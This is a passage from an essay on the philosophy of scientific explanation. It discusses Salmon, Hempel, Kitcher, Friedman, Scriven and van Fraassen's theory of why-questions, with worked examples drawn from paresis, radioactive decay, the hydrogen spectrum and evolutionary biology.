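- a division of the population into groups by every relevant factor, with the probability in each group, here 3 per cent for men with untreated syphilis and zero for the rest;
- the group to which the individual belongs, here the men with syphilis.

The division must be "homogeneous", which means that no further fact would split any group into parts with different probabilities. As far as anyone knows, uranium-238 atoms form such a group, but syphilis patients almost certainly do not, since they differ in their immune systems and much else. So the doctor's explanation is unfinished for Salmon too, but he didn't think finishing it had to make the paresis likely. If the last relevant factor raised this patient's chance of paresis to only 10 per cent, Salmon would call the explanation complete, while Hempel would say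 the paresis had not been explained.

Salmon even allowed the explaining facts to lower the probability of the event. He imagined an equal mixture of uranium-238 and polonium-214 atoms next to a Geiger counter. Polonium-214 has a half-life of about 164 millionths of a second. Over that time, an atom picked at random from the mixture has about one chance in four of decaying, while a uranium atom has about one chance in a thousand billion billion. Suppose the counter clicks and the atom that decayed was uranium. Salmon explains the decay by saying that the atom was uranium-238, although learning this reduces the probability of the decay from about a quarter to almost nothing.

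Salmon's model also lets the same facts explain opposite outcomes. Suppose a patient with a streptococcal infection has a 20 per cent chance of recovering quickly, given everything relevant about her. These facts explain her recovery whether it is quick or slow. Salmon knew many people would find this hard to accept, but he argued that if the process really is a matter of chance, nothing further distinguishes the patients who recover quickly from those who don't, so we understand both outcomes equally well.

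Van Fraassen thought that Salmon's model explains too much. The fact that an atom was uranium is relevant both to its decaying at all and to its decaying exactly halfway through the interval. On Salmon's criterion, it therefore explains the timing as well, which most people would say physics leaves unexplained. The atom's being uranium gives no reason to expect decay at the halfway point rather than at some other moment.

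Nancy Cartwright gives a plainer counterexample, in which someone sprays poison ivy with a defoliant that kills 90 per cent of the plants. If one of the plants is dead, the spraying explains why. The spraying is also relevant to the survival of the remaining tenth. If unsprayed plants almost always live, it cut each plant's chance of surviving from nearly 100 per cent to 10. Yet nobody would say that a plant is alive because someone sprayed it.

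An obvious repair is to require that the explaining fact make the event more likely. That rules out the defoliant as an explanation, but it also rules out the answer about the uranium atom, because both facts made the event less likely. The difference seems to be causal. A uranium nucleus decays because it is unstable, while the plant survived in spite of the spray. Woodward's test also separates the cases. The plant would still be alive if nobody had sprayed it, but the atom would not have set off the counter if it had belonged to a stable element.

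Cartwright also argued that a fact can explain an event without being relevant to it in Salmon's sense. Suppose, contrary to medical fact, that epilepsy can cause paresis as syphilis does, and that each illness leads to it in 10 per cent of cases. Everyone in Jones's family has exactly one of the two illnesses. Jones has syphilis and develops paresis. The syphilis explains the paresis, but anyone who knew about the family would already have put his chance of paresis at 10 per cent, and learning which illness he had would not change that. Salmon later stopped trying to define explanation by probabilities alone and turned to causal processes.

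### Biology without forecasts

Scriven ends his 1959 article by saying that the calling of evolutionary biology lies "in the tasks of explanation, not in those of prediction" (quoted in Douglas). Which animals survive depends on what happens to their habitats, and biologists can't foresee every flood, eruption or new disease. They can say that if a valley floods, animals that swim will do better than animals that don't, and after a flood they can explain why the swimmers survived. Stephen Toulmin added in 1961 that no scientist had ever used Darwin's theory to predict a new species, although many competent scientists thought it explained a great deal.

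Hempel answered Toulmin by separating the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story records that dinosaurs appeared and later died out, but it doesn't explain why. To explain the extinction, biologists would need many further facts about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. Hempel said that any facts sufficient to make the extinction at least probable could also have been used to predict it. Most scientists now explain the extinction by the impact of a large asteroid. That supports his reply, because anyone who had known the asteroid was coming would have had good reason to expect many extinctions. Similarly, nobody may be able to foresee Scriven's flood, but the thesis concerns what someone could have predicted if they had known about it.

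Morton Beckner, a philosopher of biology, pointed out that many evolutionary explanations show only that something *could* have happened. To explain the giraffe's neck, biologists described a process in which food ran short, and taller animals reached more of it and left more young. This process relied only on accepted genetics and natural selection, and it ended with a long neck. But the biologists had no independent evidence that food had run short in this way. Van Fraassen objected that showing that a fact fits a theory isn't enough to explain it, because a theory is consistent with any fact about which it has no consequences.

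A story about what could have happened can still lead to predictions. If giraffes gain by feeding above smaller animals, then keeping those animals away from a tree should remove the advantage of the higher leaves. Elissa Cameron and Johan du Toit tested this in South Africa and published the result in 2007. On ordinary trees, the higher shoots carried more leaf. On trees they had fenced off for a growing season, the difference disappeared. This shows that giraffes gain from their height now, but not that the same advantage lengthened their necks in the past.

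Palaeontologists have also used evolutionary theory to decide where to dig. By the 1990s they knew of fish with sturdy, limb-like fins from about 380 million years ago and four-limbed animals from about 365 million years ago. Ted Daeschler, Neil Shubin and Farish Jenkins reasoned that an intermediate form should be found in rocks of an age between the two that had formed in shallow streams. Such rocks are exposed on Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, and after several expeditions they found *Tiktaalik* there in 2004. It has scales and fins like a fish, but it also has a neck and wrist-like bones in its fins.

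In 2010 another team described what they took to be footprints of four-limbed animals in Polish rocks around 390 million years old. If they are right, such animals existed well before *Tiktaalik*, and the search for it succeeded even though it was based on the wrong dates for the move from fins to legs. Either way, the searchers predicted where they would find a fossil. Their success doesn't show that someone who knew everything about the fish of 380 million years ago could have predicted legs, which the symmetry thesis would require of any explanation of legs.

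The evolution of influenza can be partly predicted. The virus changes fast, and experts must choose the strains for a vaccine months before the season in which people will need it. In *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, Richard Neher, Colin Russell and Boris Shraiman (2014) reconstructed family trees from the genetic sequences of past H3N2 viruses. A lineage that has recently produced many branches has probably been spreading well, so they predicted that it would give rise to the next season's viruses. Their choice was close to the best possible in about 30 per cent of cases, and the method was informative in 16 of 19 years. Differences in how well the strains spread both explain which strain prevails and help to predict it.

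An experiment on bacteria shows the limits of such forecasts. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain, and they have been evolving in flasks ever since. He and two colleagues reported in 2013 that a simple curve, fitted to the first 20,000 generations, forecast the bacteria's average fitness well up to generation 50,000. But the flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations began to live on it, a change that a curve for average fitness can't forecast.

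Nobody had predicted this, but Lenski's group later explained it in detail. A copying error had duplicated a stretch of DNA and put the gene for taking in citrate under the control of a switch that works when oxygen is present. Earlier mutations had helped make this possible. If the error was a matter of chance, as the uranium decay seems to be, even someone who knew everything about the flask the day before would have had no reason to expect it. This is a much better case for Scriven than the flood, because the knowledge needed to predict the error may not have existed.

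### The event or its chance

Hempel's thesis can still hold if physics doesn't explain single decays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that quantum mechanics explains only the probability of a decay, not the decay itself. The explanation would then be an ordinary deduction, and Hempel gives an example. If each atom has a fixed chance of decaying in a given time, the waiting times between flashes on a detector must vary in a definite way, with about 5 per cent of them more than three times as long as the average. Anyone who can explain this pattern could also have predicted it.

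The psychologist James Greeno took a similar view of the social sciences. In van Fraassen's summary of his position, sociology explains how delinquency varies with things like neighbourhood and parents' income, but it can't explain, and was never meant to explain, why Albert, who lives in San Francisco and has a well-paid father, steals a car.

The best argument for this view is that two uranium atoms can be alike in every physical respect, yet one decays tonight and the other doesn't. It is hard to see how anything true of both atoms could explain why the first one decayed. But the same argument would also rule out explanations that Hempel accepts. Suppose that penicillin cures 95 per cent of patients and that nothing else distinguishes them from the other 5 per cent. Then everything else true of a patient who recovers is also true of one who doesn't, so the recovery has no explanation either.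 The argument therefore doesn't support Hempel's claim that statistical laws explain likely events but not unlikely ones.

Hempel wanted an explanation to show that an event was governed by laws and that it was to be expected. According to Salmon, the philosopher Peter Railton saw that an improbable decay meets only the first requirement. Railton thought that only the laws mattered, so a decay can have a perfectly good explanation however unlikely it was. This fits the way people talk about Geiger counters and the citrate-eating bacteria better than the view that we can explain only an event's chance of happening. But it also means accepting that we may be able to explain an atom's decay without explaining why that atom decayed and its neighbour did not.

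Even on Railton's view, a weaker form of Hempel's thesis remains. Someone who knew the explaining facts in time could have stated the correct chance of the event, and that chance is a prediction that others can check over many cases. A doctor in Boeck's clinic who gave every untreated patient a 3 per cent chance of paresis would have been about right. If forced to answer yes or no for each patient, she would have said no every time and been right about 460 of Bruusgaard's patients and wrong about 13.

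## The hydrogen spectrum and the spilled ink

Most examples in the philosophical debate are particular facts, such as a patient's paresis, an atom's decay or the shadow of a flagpole. They fit the consensus, reported by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, that explanations relate events to theories. But scientists often want to explain something that happens every time, and some of the most admired explanations in physics are of this kind. Friedman's *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) gives as typical questions why water turns to steam when heated and why the planets obey Kepler's laws. He thought that explanations of particular events were comparatively rare in the physical sciences, and perhaps confined to geology and astronomy. This seems too strong if the claim covers applied science, where, as Salmon pointed out, investigators explain air crashes and other disasters.

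### Why hydrogen glows in certain colours

An electric current makes thin hydrogen gas glow, and a prism splits the glow into separate coloured lines. The Swedish physicist Anders Ångström measured four of them, at wavelengths of about 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres (billionths of a metre). In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that fits all four:

wavelength = 364.56 × n² ÷ (n² − 4)

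Putting n = 3, 4, 5 and 6 into Balmer's formula gives Ångström's figures to within about a hundredth of a nanometre. Putting n = 7 gives a line at 397 nanometres, which Balmer had never heard of. A colleague then told him that others had already measured it, along with several more lines. This was a prediction in Douglas's sense, but Balmer did not know why the formula worked.

Niels Bohr offered a reason in 1913. He pictured hydrogen's single electron circling the nucleus, held in orbit by electrical attraction. On the physics of the time, the orbit could have any size. Bohr supposed that only certain orbits are possible, those in which the electron's mass times its speed times the radius is a whole-number multiple of h/2π, where h is Planck's constant. With this rule and the ordinary law of electrical attraction, the energy of the electron in the nth orbit comes out as

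energy = −13.606 ÷ n² electronvolts

The energy is negative because it takes work to pull the electron away. The figure of 13.606 depends only on the electron's mass and charge and some constants of nature, which physicists can measure without looking at hydrogen's spectrum. (With the values available to Bohr, the corresponding figure was about 6 per cent too low.)

Bohr also supposed that an atom gives out light when its electron drops from a higher orbit to a lower one, and that the light carries off the difference in energy. For a drop from orbit n to orbit 2, the difference is

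13.606 × (1/4 − 1/n²) = 13.606 × (n² − 4) ÷ 4n²

The wavelength of light in nanometres is 1,239.8 divided by its energy in electronvolts. Dividing gives

wavelength = (4 × 1,239.8 ÷ 13.606) × n² ÷ (n² − 4) = 364.5 × n² ÷ (n² − 4)

which is Balmer's formula. For a drop from orbit 3 the energy is 1.890 electronvolts and the wavelength is 656.1 nanometres. The measured value for the red line is 656.3, and the small difference disappears if one allows for the slight movement of the nucleus and the effect of air on wavelengths.

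The derivation also predicted other series of lines, because it allows the electron to stop at orbits other than orbit 2. In 1922 Frederick Brackett found the infrared series that ends at orbit 4.

The philosopher Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, lists Bohr's argument among the model explanations that come very close to Hempel's ideal. But electrons do not travel in the orbits Bohr described, and quantum mechanics replaced his theory within about a dozen years. Hempel and Oppenheim required true premises, so on their account Bohr never explained the spectrum. However, quantum mechanics gives the same energy levels. The second half of the derivation, from the levels to the lines, is therefore still a good explanation, and only Bohr's account of why hydrogen has those levels has failed.

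Bohr's argument explains a regularity. It applies to any glowing hydrogen, in a laboratory or a star, without reference to a particular place or time. One could apply it to a single event by asking why this tube gave out red light this morning. We can deduce the wavelength from Balmer's formula and the fact that the tube held hydrogen, but "all hydrogen does that" is a poor answer. Salmon relates Bromberger's example of someone who asks why a certain live oak keeps its leaves in winter. Bromberger thought that the reply "All live oaks do" rejects the question instead of answering it, because the question suggested that this tree was unusual. Kitcher thinks such a question may really be about the whole class, in which case stating the regularity doesn't answer it.

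Boyle's law is a more familiar regularity. At a constant temperature, the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume stays the same, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. According to the kinetic theory, a gas consists of molecules flying about, and its pressure is the effect of their bouncing off the walls. Take one molecule of mass m, flying back and forth at speed u in a box of length L. It hits a given end wall once every 2L/u seconds and each time gives the wall a momentum of 2mu, so the average force is mu²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure, and since length times area is volume,

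pressure × volume = mu²

The same reasoning works for all the molecules together. The right-hand side depends on the number of molecules and their average squared speed, which does not change at a fixed temperature. Real gases obey Boyle's law only approximately because their molecules have size and exert forces on each other, which the argument ignores.

One could try to turn this into an explanation of a particular event by tracing every molecule in one bottle of gas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if someone managed it, the account would leave out the important fact that a vast number of other paths would have produced the same pressure.

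### Explaining a law by another law

Hempel and Oppenheim said that one explains a regularity by deducing it from a more comprehensive regularity, as physicists deduced the law of refraction from the wave theory of light. But their exact definition of explanation covered only particular events, for a reason they gave in a footnote.

Joining Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Boyle's law with the word "and" gives a true statement about both planets and gases. Kepler's laws follow from this statement, and the deduction meets all four of the DN conditions. But it explains nothing about the planets, because it deduces Kepler's laws from themselves plus a law about gases. Deducing them from Newton's laws does explain them. Hempel and Oppenheim wanted to say that Newton's laws are on a higher level, but could not say what makes one law higher than another, and left this as an open problem. According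 to Salmon, Hempel's long 1965 essay doesn't try to solve it either.

Friedman proposed that a theory explains laws by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. Before the kinetic theory, physicists had to accept separately that gases obey Boyle's law, diffuse at certain rates, and take certain amounts of heat to warm up. Afterwards they only had to accept that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also cover planets and falling stones. We may not know why the laws of mechanics hold, but we have fewer unexplained facts than before.

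This requires a way of counting facts. Kepler's laws and Boyle's law can be joined into one statement, and any single law can be rewritten as several. Friedman therefore counted statements as separate only if they are independently acceptable, meaning roughly that we could have enough evidence for one without having enough for the other. Astronomers had evidence for Kepler's laws that had nothing to do with gases, so joining them to Boyle's law doesn't reduce the number of separate statements.

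Kitcher objected that this definition excludes good explanations too. *Explanation = unification?*, by Roche and Sober, gives the example of a gas that expands without gaining or losing heat. Physicists explain its behaviour by combining the gas laws with the conservation of energy. These are independently acceptable, so on Friedman's definition the combination can't explain anything. The definition also seems to exclude Bohr's derivation, because the derivation combines the law of electrical attraction with a rule about the energy of light, and each had independent support.

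Roche and Sober think they can repair this by requiring every part of the premises to contribute to the conclusion. Boyle's law, for example, contributes nothing when someone deduces Kepler's laws. They regard another problem as more serious. Suppose that physicists had established Bohr's theory from other evidence before anyone looked at hydrogen's light. Their only reason to believe Balmer's formula would have been that it followed from the theory. The formula would then not have been independently acceptable, so on Friedman's definition the theory would not have explained it until somebody measured the lines. But whether energy levels explain spectral lines surely doesn't depend on which physicists discovered first. This result conflicts with Friedman's own aim of making explanation objective.

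Kitcher kept the idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of facts. A pattern is a derivation with blanks and instructions for filling them. A simple pattern for spectra might be "Atom A has energy levels X and Y; light carries off the difference; so A gives out light of wavelength Z." The best set yields the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, provided that the patterns tightly restrict what can fill the blanks. The trick with Kepler's and Boyle's laws does poorly by this standard because "join the law to some other law, then deduce it" works for any law.

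Kitcher also applied his theory to the flagpole. One pattern of argument explains the size of almost anything, from a pole to a mountain, by how it came into being and what has happened to it since. Adding a second pattern that deduces sizes from shadows would give no new conclusions, and using it in place of the first would leave out everything that casts no suitable shadow. So the shadow does not explain the height of the pole.

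This works less well when the two directions are equally useful. Newton's laws allow an astronomer to calculate the planets' positions next year from their positions now, or the reverse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, following an objection by Eric Barnes, both calculations use the same laws and the same kinds of facts, and there are as many of one as of the other. Kitcher's standard therefore can't favour either, although people normally think that the present explains the future and not the reverse. Gijsbers, in *Unification*, likewise argues that Kitcher's theory cannot produce the direction in time that causal explanations have. One possible reply, which Kitcher did not want to make, is that basic physics has no such direction. He thought that our judgements about causes come from our attempts to unify, but in this case unifying does not favour either direction.

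There are also explanations that don't unify anything. Roche and Sober ask why a certain rose and a certain fire hydrant are both red. Each is red for a separate reason, and the match is a coincidence. Roche and Sober allow that unification may still be the right account of how laws explain other laws.

### A knee, a table and a bottle of ink

Bohr's explanation and the kinetic theory differ from the reported consensus only in what they explain. Scriven, who raised the case of paresis, thought that an explanation did not need a theory, or even a law.

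In Scriven's example, you reach for a dictionary and your knee catches the edge of a table. A bottle of ink tips over, and the ink runs off the table and ruins the carpet. If someone asks how the carpet got stained, you can say that you knocked over the ink. Scriven held that this explanation is complete and that you can be quite certain of it. A caveman could have given it with equal confidence, and discovering the laws of elasticity and inertia has not made it more certain. He also doubted that anyone could supply the missing law. "If you knock a table hard enough, the bottle will fall over" is hardly informative, because "hard enough" seems to mean only "hard enough to make the bottle fall over".

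Scriven thought that a law can justify an explanation without being part of it. Salmon illustrates this view with a car radiator that bursts because the car stood outside without antifreeze on a very cold night. If somebody doubts this explanation, one can defend it by mentioning that water expands when it freezes, but in Scriven's view the explanation was already complete without that law. His view has some merit, since Hempel treated the rules of logic in much the same way. Hempel required an explanation to be a valid deduction, but not to state the rules that make it valid.

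Hempel replied that the word "because" already implies a law. Without some general connection, the account would be only a story in which first the table shook, then the bottle fell, and then the carpet had ink on it. He also questioned the caveman's certainty. A caveman might assume that any dark or cloudy liquid stains any cloth, and so wrongly expect mercury to stain a carpet. If his explanation of the ink stain rests on that assumption, it rests on something false. Hempel said that whether a precise law is lacking depends on what one is trying to explain. Nobody has explained the exact shape of the stain, which can't be deduced. It is much easier to derive from known laws that an open bottle spills when it tips over.

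The people who give and accept the explanation usually can't state the law this reply relies on. Woodward objected that a law they don't know can hardly make the explanation enlightening to them. The reply also makes the symmetry thesis hard to test. If the full explanation of the ink stain contains laws that nobody has written down, it may well be true that this explanation would have served as a prediction, but nobody has ever given it.

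Historians face a worse form of the same problem. In *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, the philosopher of history William Dray challenged the idea that historical explanations require laws. He pointed out that a law covering a real historical event might need so many qualifications that it fitted only that event. Hempel agreed that some such "laws" are empty. "Anyone exactly like Hitler, in exactly his circumstances, decides to invade Russia" adds nothing to the statement that Hitler decided to invade Russia. But Hempel maintained that a properly general statement could be a law even if it happened to have only one instance.

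On Woodward's account, the knee explains the spill because the bottle would have stayed upright if the knee had not hit the table. To know this, you need some general knowledge about tables and bottles, but not a law without exceptions. So Hempel was probably right that the explanation isn't only about one event. Even if he was also right that it needs a law, "bottles tend to fall over when something jolts the table" isn't a theory.

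### Explaining by mechanism

Biologists often explain things by describing how they work. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver built a philosophical account around this practice in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. One of their examples is how a nerve cell passes a signal to its neighbour. An electrical pulse reaches the end of the cell and opens channels that let in calcium. The calcium makes small packets of a chemical merge with the cell's outer membrane and release their contents. The chemical drifts across a narrow gap and attaches to the next cell, where it can start or prevent another pulse.

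The entities here include the channels and packets, and the activities are what they do, such as opening and merging. The order and position of the parts matter as much as the parts themselves, because the chemical would not affect the next cell if the gap were too wide. Machamer, Darden and Craver did not think there had to be a law for each step. They thought that if we know calcium makes the packets merge with the membrane, we add nothing by saying that it does so in accordance with a law.

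Like Bohr's derivation, this explains something that happens repeatedly, but it does so by describing parts and what they do, without requiring anyone to deduce anything. It also does not require the process to succeed every time. At some connections in the brain, most pulses release no chemical, but when one does, the mechanism still explains how the signal got across, much as syphilis explains paresis in the few patients who develop it.

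Kitcher had already raised a difficulty for explanations of this kind. Chemists say that neon does not combine with other elements because its outermost shell of electrons is full. If someone followed a sample of neon through many encounters with other substances, the full shell would be part of what happened every time, but so would many other things. Chemists pick out the shell because they have a general theory of how atoms bond. Kitcher concluded that one can't find the fundamental mechanism just by studying individual cases. His objection is weaker for the nerve cell, since biologists can block the calcium channels and see that the signal stops. But they chose to test the calcium because they already knew a good deal about cells, so general knowledge still plays a part in finding a mechanism, even if the finished explanation states no law.

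Salmon (1990) thought that the causal and unification views of explanation could by then be largely reconciled. Even that would fall well short of the consensus the review reports. Most of these philosophers would accept that a theory can explain an event, as astronomy explains an eclipse. But for Friedman, what needs explaining is usually a regularity, and for Scriven, the knock of a knee can be enough to explain spilled ink. Van Fraassen, whom the review cites for its consensus, thought that one must also know the context in which someone asks why.

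## The tower and its shadow: van Fraassen's theory

Over tea at a French country house, a guest notices that the shadow of a tower has almost reached his chair. He complains by asking why the tower must have such a long shadow, and his host, the Chevalier, answers the question. The tower marks the spot where, by family tradition, an ancestor of the Chevalier greeted Marie Antoinette. The Chevalier built it in 1930, when she would have been 175 years old, and made it 175 feet high. Since the sun keeps to its course and light travels in straight lines, the height of the tower determines the length of its shadow.

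Late that night a housemaid tells the guest a different story, then leaves through the wall. She says the tower stands where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so it had to be that high.

Van Fraassen tells this ghost story in the chapter that follows *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*. The Chevalier explains the shadow's length by the tower's height, as with the flagpole, while the housemaid explains the tower's height by the shadow's length. Van Fraassen thought such asymmetries come from the interests of the people asking, not from the world. If he was right, a change of interests should sometimes reverse them, and he offered the story as an example.

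Kitcher did not accept this, as Renato Cani recounts in *The Pragmatics of Explanation* (2016). In the housemaid's story, the Chevalier's intention to cast a shadow of a certain length explains the tower's height, and the shadow itself does not. Woodward's test gives the same result. If someone had lit up the far end of the shadow with a lamp, the tower would still have been 175 feet high, but if the Chevalier had wanted to shade a nearer terrace, he would have built a lower tower. Cani defends van Fraassen but concedes that van Fraassen reinterpreted the problem of asymmetry and did not solve it in the form that troubled Hempel. This is a large concession, because Hempel's critics wanted to know why the surveyor's calculation does not explain the height of an ordinary flagpole, whose builder never thought about its shadow.

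### What a why-question contains

The story illustrates van Fraassen's theory, whose main idea is that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the question's wording rarely shows exactly what someone is asking. He took this point from unpublished work by Bengt Hansson. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why he ate the apple rather than another fruit in the garden, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the second question but not the first, since any fruit would have satisfied his hunger. Both questions have the same topic, that Adam ate the apple, but they differ in their contrast class, which is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, including the topic itself.

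Two people can agree on the alternatives and still want different kinds of reason. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. Normally this would be cheeky, because the father wants to hear something like "We're expecting company". But if they are rewiring the house and the father is afraid he has caused a short circuit, the reply is what he needs. Van Fraassen used the term "relevance relation" for the kind of reason someone is asking for, which may be a cause, a motive, a function or something else.

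People who want a cause may want different ones. N. R. Hanson imagined a fatal road accident that a doctor attributes to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. Van Fraassen argued that we cannot simply combine these answers into a longer one. The planner takes the faulty brake as given and thinks that lower shrubs would have prevented the death, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given. An engineer's model of the accident might cover both changes, but anyone who used it would still have to choose which to mention. Van Fraassen even thought that an all-knowing being with no particular interests would have no explanations, because no why-question would arise for it, although it would have all the information needed to answer ours.

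A why-question Q therefore consists of a topic P, a contrast class X and a relevance relation R:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". For the copper in water, P is that the shared temperature is 22.5° C, X contains the other temperatures it might have been, and A could give the masses and starting temperatures. Anyone who gives this answer asserts that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that A is true. The word "because" adds only that A is relevant, meaning that it bears the relation R to P and X. For van Fraassen, "because" does not refer to any necessity in nature. Suppose you ask a man why he got up at seven. If you want to know what led up to it, he can say "because the milkman woke me". If you want to know his motive, he may say that he had no real reason, and mention the milkman without a "because".

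A why-question presupposes whatever all its direct answers imply:

- P is true.
- No other member of X is true.
- At least one true proposition bears R to P and X.

People ask questions against a background of accepted theories and known facts, which van Fraassen called K. A why-question arises if K implies the first two presuppositions and does not imply that the third is false. K need not contain the answer, or even imply that there is one.

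Some questions do not arise even though their topic is plainly true. The Galileans rejected the Aristotelians' question of why a body keeps moving when nothing pushes it. What counts as a proper question can also change more than once. Before Lavoisier, chemists explained the qualities of compounds. In the nineteenth century they stopped regarding these qualities as something to explain, and later they began explaining them again.

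This definition makes explaining different from predicting. A why-question arises only once people accept that its topic is true, whereas a prediction is about something the predictor does not yet know. Hempel and Oppenheim had noticed this difference but called it merely pragmatic. Van Fraassen agreed that it was pragmatic, but he thought such pragmatic matters were what turned a description into an explanation.

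### Why John has paresis

John has paresis and his brothers do not. If their mother asks why he, of all her sons, has this disease, the contrast class contains "John has paresis" and the same statement about each of his brothers. The doctor can answer that John had untreated syphilis and his brothers didn't. But suppose someone asks the same question just after hearing that every member of John's country club has had untreated syphilis. The alternatives are now that other members of the club have paresis. It is still true that John had untreated syphilis, but saying so doesn't help, because the other members had it too.

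Van Fraassen thought this was why the example seemed so puzzling. It also suggests that Scriven and Hempel were partly answering different questions. Scriven had something like the mother's question in mind, while Hempel was asking why this patient fell ill and not the others who were infected.

Cani's claim that the question about the country club does not arise seems too strong. It would fail to arise only if medicine implied that nothing relevant distinguishes John from the other members, and van Fraassen wrote that medicine is incomplete and that researchers hope to find the answer some day. So the question does arise, but nobody can answer it yet. Suppose instead that someone asks why the uranium atom decayed tonight and not tomorrow, and wants to hear of an earlier event that made tonight more likely. Standard quantum theory implies that there was no such event, so this question, unlike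 the one about the country club, does not arise. But "Why did this atom decay, and not the lead atom next to it?" does arise, and "because it was uranium" answers it.

The contrast class does not solve every problem. Hansson had proposed that A is a good answer if, given A, the topic is more probable than the average member of the contrast class. By this standard, the barometer explains the storm and the shadow explains the flagpole. Van Fraassen used the relevance relation to handle such cases.

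### Judging an answer

A relevant answer can still be bad. Van Fraassen suggested three tests for judging an answer, though he said he was rather less confident in them than in the rest of the theory. The simplest test is how probable A is, given K. If K implies that A is false, the answer is no good.

The next test is how far A favours the topic over the other members of the contrast class. Anyone who asks why John has paresis already knows that he has it, so its probability given everything they know is 1, and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen therefore used only a part of K, which he called K(Q). It contains the general theories and some other known facts, but nothing that implies the fact to be explained. He admitted that neither he nor anyone else could say much about how to select this part, and he left the selection to the context. A gets the highest marks if K(Q) and A together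 imply the topic and rule out the alternatives, as in the calculation for the copper in water. Van Fraassen's theory thus keeps Hempel's standard as the best possible result on one of its tests.

An answer that falls short of this can still do well by making the topic stand out from its alternatives. Surprisingly, it can do so while making the topic less probable. Van Fraassen gave only the numbers for this, but they fit a story about a lost parcel, which has turned up at depot 1 out of a thousand depots. On the usual routes, depot 1 and nine others each had a probability of 0.099 of receiving it. The other 990 depots shared the remaining 0.01, which is about 0.00001 each. Then someone explains that the label had come off. Of the parcels that lose their labels, 9 per cent go to depot 1 and the rest go at random to the other 999 depots. The probabilities are now:

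depot 1: 0.090

each other depot: 0.91 ÷ 999 ≈ 0.00091

The missing label has lowered the probability of depot 1 from 0.099 to 0.090. But depot 1 was only as likely as each of nine others before, and now it is about 99 times as likely as any other depot.

Here a fact helps to explain something without helping to predict it. A clerk guessing the parcel's destination would have given his best guess a 9.9 per cent chance of being right if he knew nothing about the label, but only 9 per cent if he knew it was missing.

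It isn't clear how well this answer does on van Fraassen's criteria. He said that an answer should raise the lowest odds of the topic against any alternative and reduce the number of alternatives at those odds. The missing label raises the lowest odds from even to about 99 to 1, but it also raises the number of depots at those odds from 9 to 999. He deliberately gave no formula for combining the two criteria.

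Van Fraassen hoped that the example would make Salmon's improbable explanations less puzzling, but it works only if there are at least three alternatives. With two, anything that makes one less probable makes the other more probable, so a good answer has to raise the probability of the topic. Like the simple repair to Salmon's model, this requirement rules out the defoliant as the reason a plant is alive, but it also rules out "because it was uranium" as an answer for the atom in Salmon's mixture.

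The remaining test compares A with other possible answers. One answer may be more probable than another, or favour the topic more, or screen the other off. In van Fraassen's example of screening off, a university rejected Janet's application. Women there had a lower admission rate than men, so "because she is a woman" seems to be an answer. But each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, and women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that history admits 20 per cent of its applicants and chemistry 60 per cent. Of 100 women, 80 apply to history and 20 to chemistry, and 28 get in. Of 100 men, 20 apply to history and 80 to chemistry, and 52 get in. Once we know that Janet applied to history, her chance of admission is 20 per cent whether or not we also know that she is a woman, so "she applied to history" is the better answer.

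The opposite can happen too. In another of van Fraassen's examples, which he took from Cartwright, smoking makes no difference to the overall probability of heart disease, but only because smokers exercise more. Smoking raises the risk both among people who exercise and among people who don't. Van Fraassen concluded that smoking favours heart disease, since it raises the risk whichever group Tom, the patient, belongs to.

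He also cautioned that an answer can be good even if another answer screens it off. If Peter died of a heavy blow to the head, a statement of exactly how hard the blow was would screen off that simpler answer, which would still be a good one. In a process where each state fixes the next, every state that could serve as an answer is screened off by another that is just as good.

### An application of science

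Van Fraassen's theory of explanation is part of a wider view of science that he called constructive empiricism. On this view, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning they agree with everything observable. To accept a theory, a scientist must believe that it is empirically adequate and commit herself to working with it, but she need not believe that it is true. As Salmon points out, a constructive empiricist is agnostic about whether atoms exist, whereas some earlier philosophers denied that they do.

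Explanation seems to be a problem for this view. Scientific realists argue that if a theory explains the facts well, we have a reason to believe it is true beyond its agreement with observation. Van Fraassen replied that an explanation contains the same kind of information as a description. It counts as an explanation because it answers somebody's question, and people's interest in a question is not evidence that a theory is true. He therefore called scientific explanation "an application of science" rather than pure science. He pointed out that we also use theories to control things, but it would be silly to talk about a theory's "control power" as a special quality.

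Van Fraassen had some support from history. People readily say that Bohr's theory explained the hydrogen spectrum, although they know the theory is false. Newton published his theory of gravity while admitting that he had not found gravity's cause, but he could hardly have published a theory that contradicted itself. So explanation, unlike consistency, isn't a minimum requirement for a theory. A realist could reply that Bohr's theory explained as much as it did because it was at least right about hydrogen's energy levels.

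Salmon's example is more awkward for van Fraassen. In 1976 many people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia fell ill at nearly the same time. Salmon says that nobody could explain this satisfactorily until investigators identified the bacterium responsible and located its source. He concluded that explaining things often means discovering hidden mechanisms. Van Fraassen could reply that doctors used a theory about a bacterium to answer their question without having to believe that the bacterium existed. This is consistent, but few doctors would describe what they had learned that way.

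Van Fraassen thought explanation was a relation between theory, fact and context. He concluded that the discussion of explanation "went wrong at the very beginning", when philosophers took explanation to be a relation between only theory and fact, as description is.

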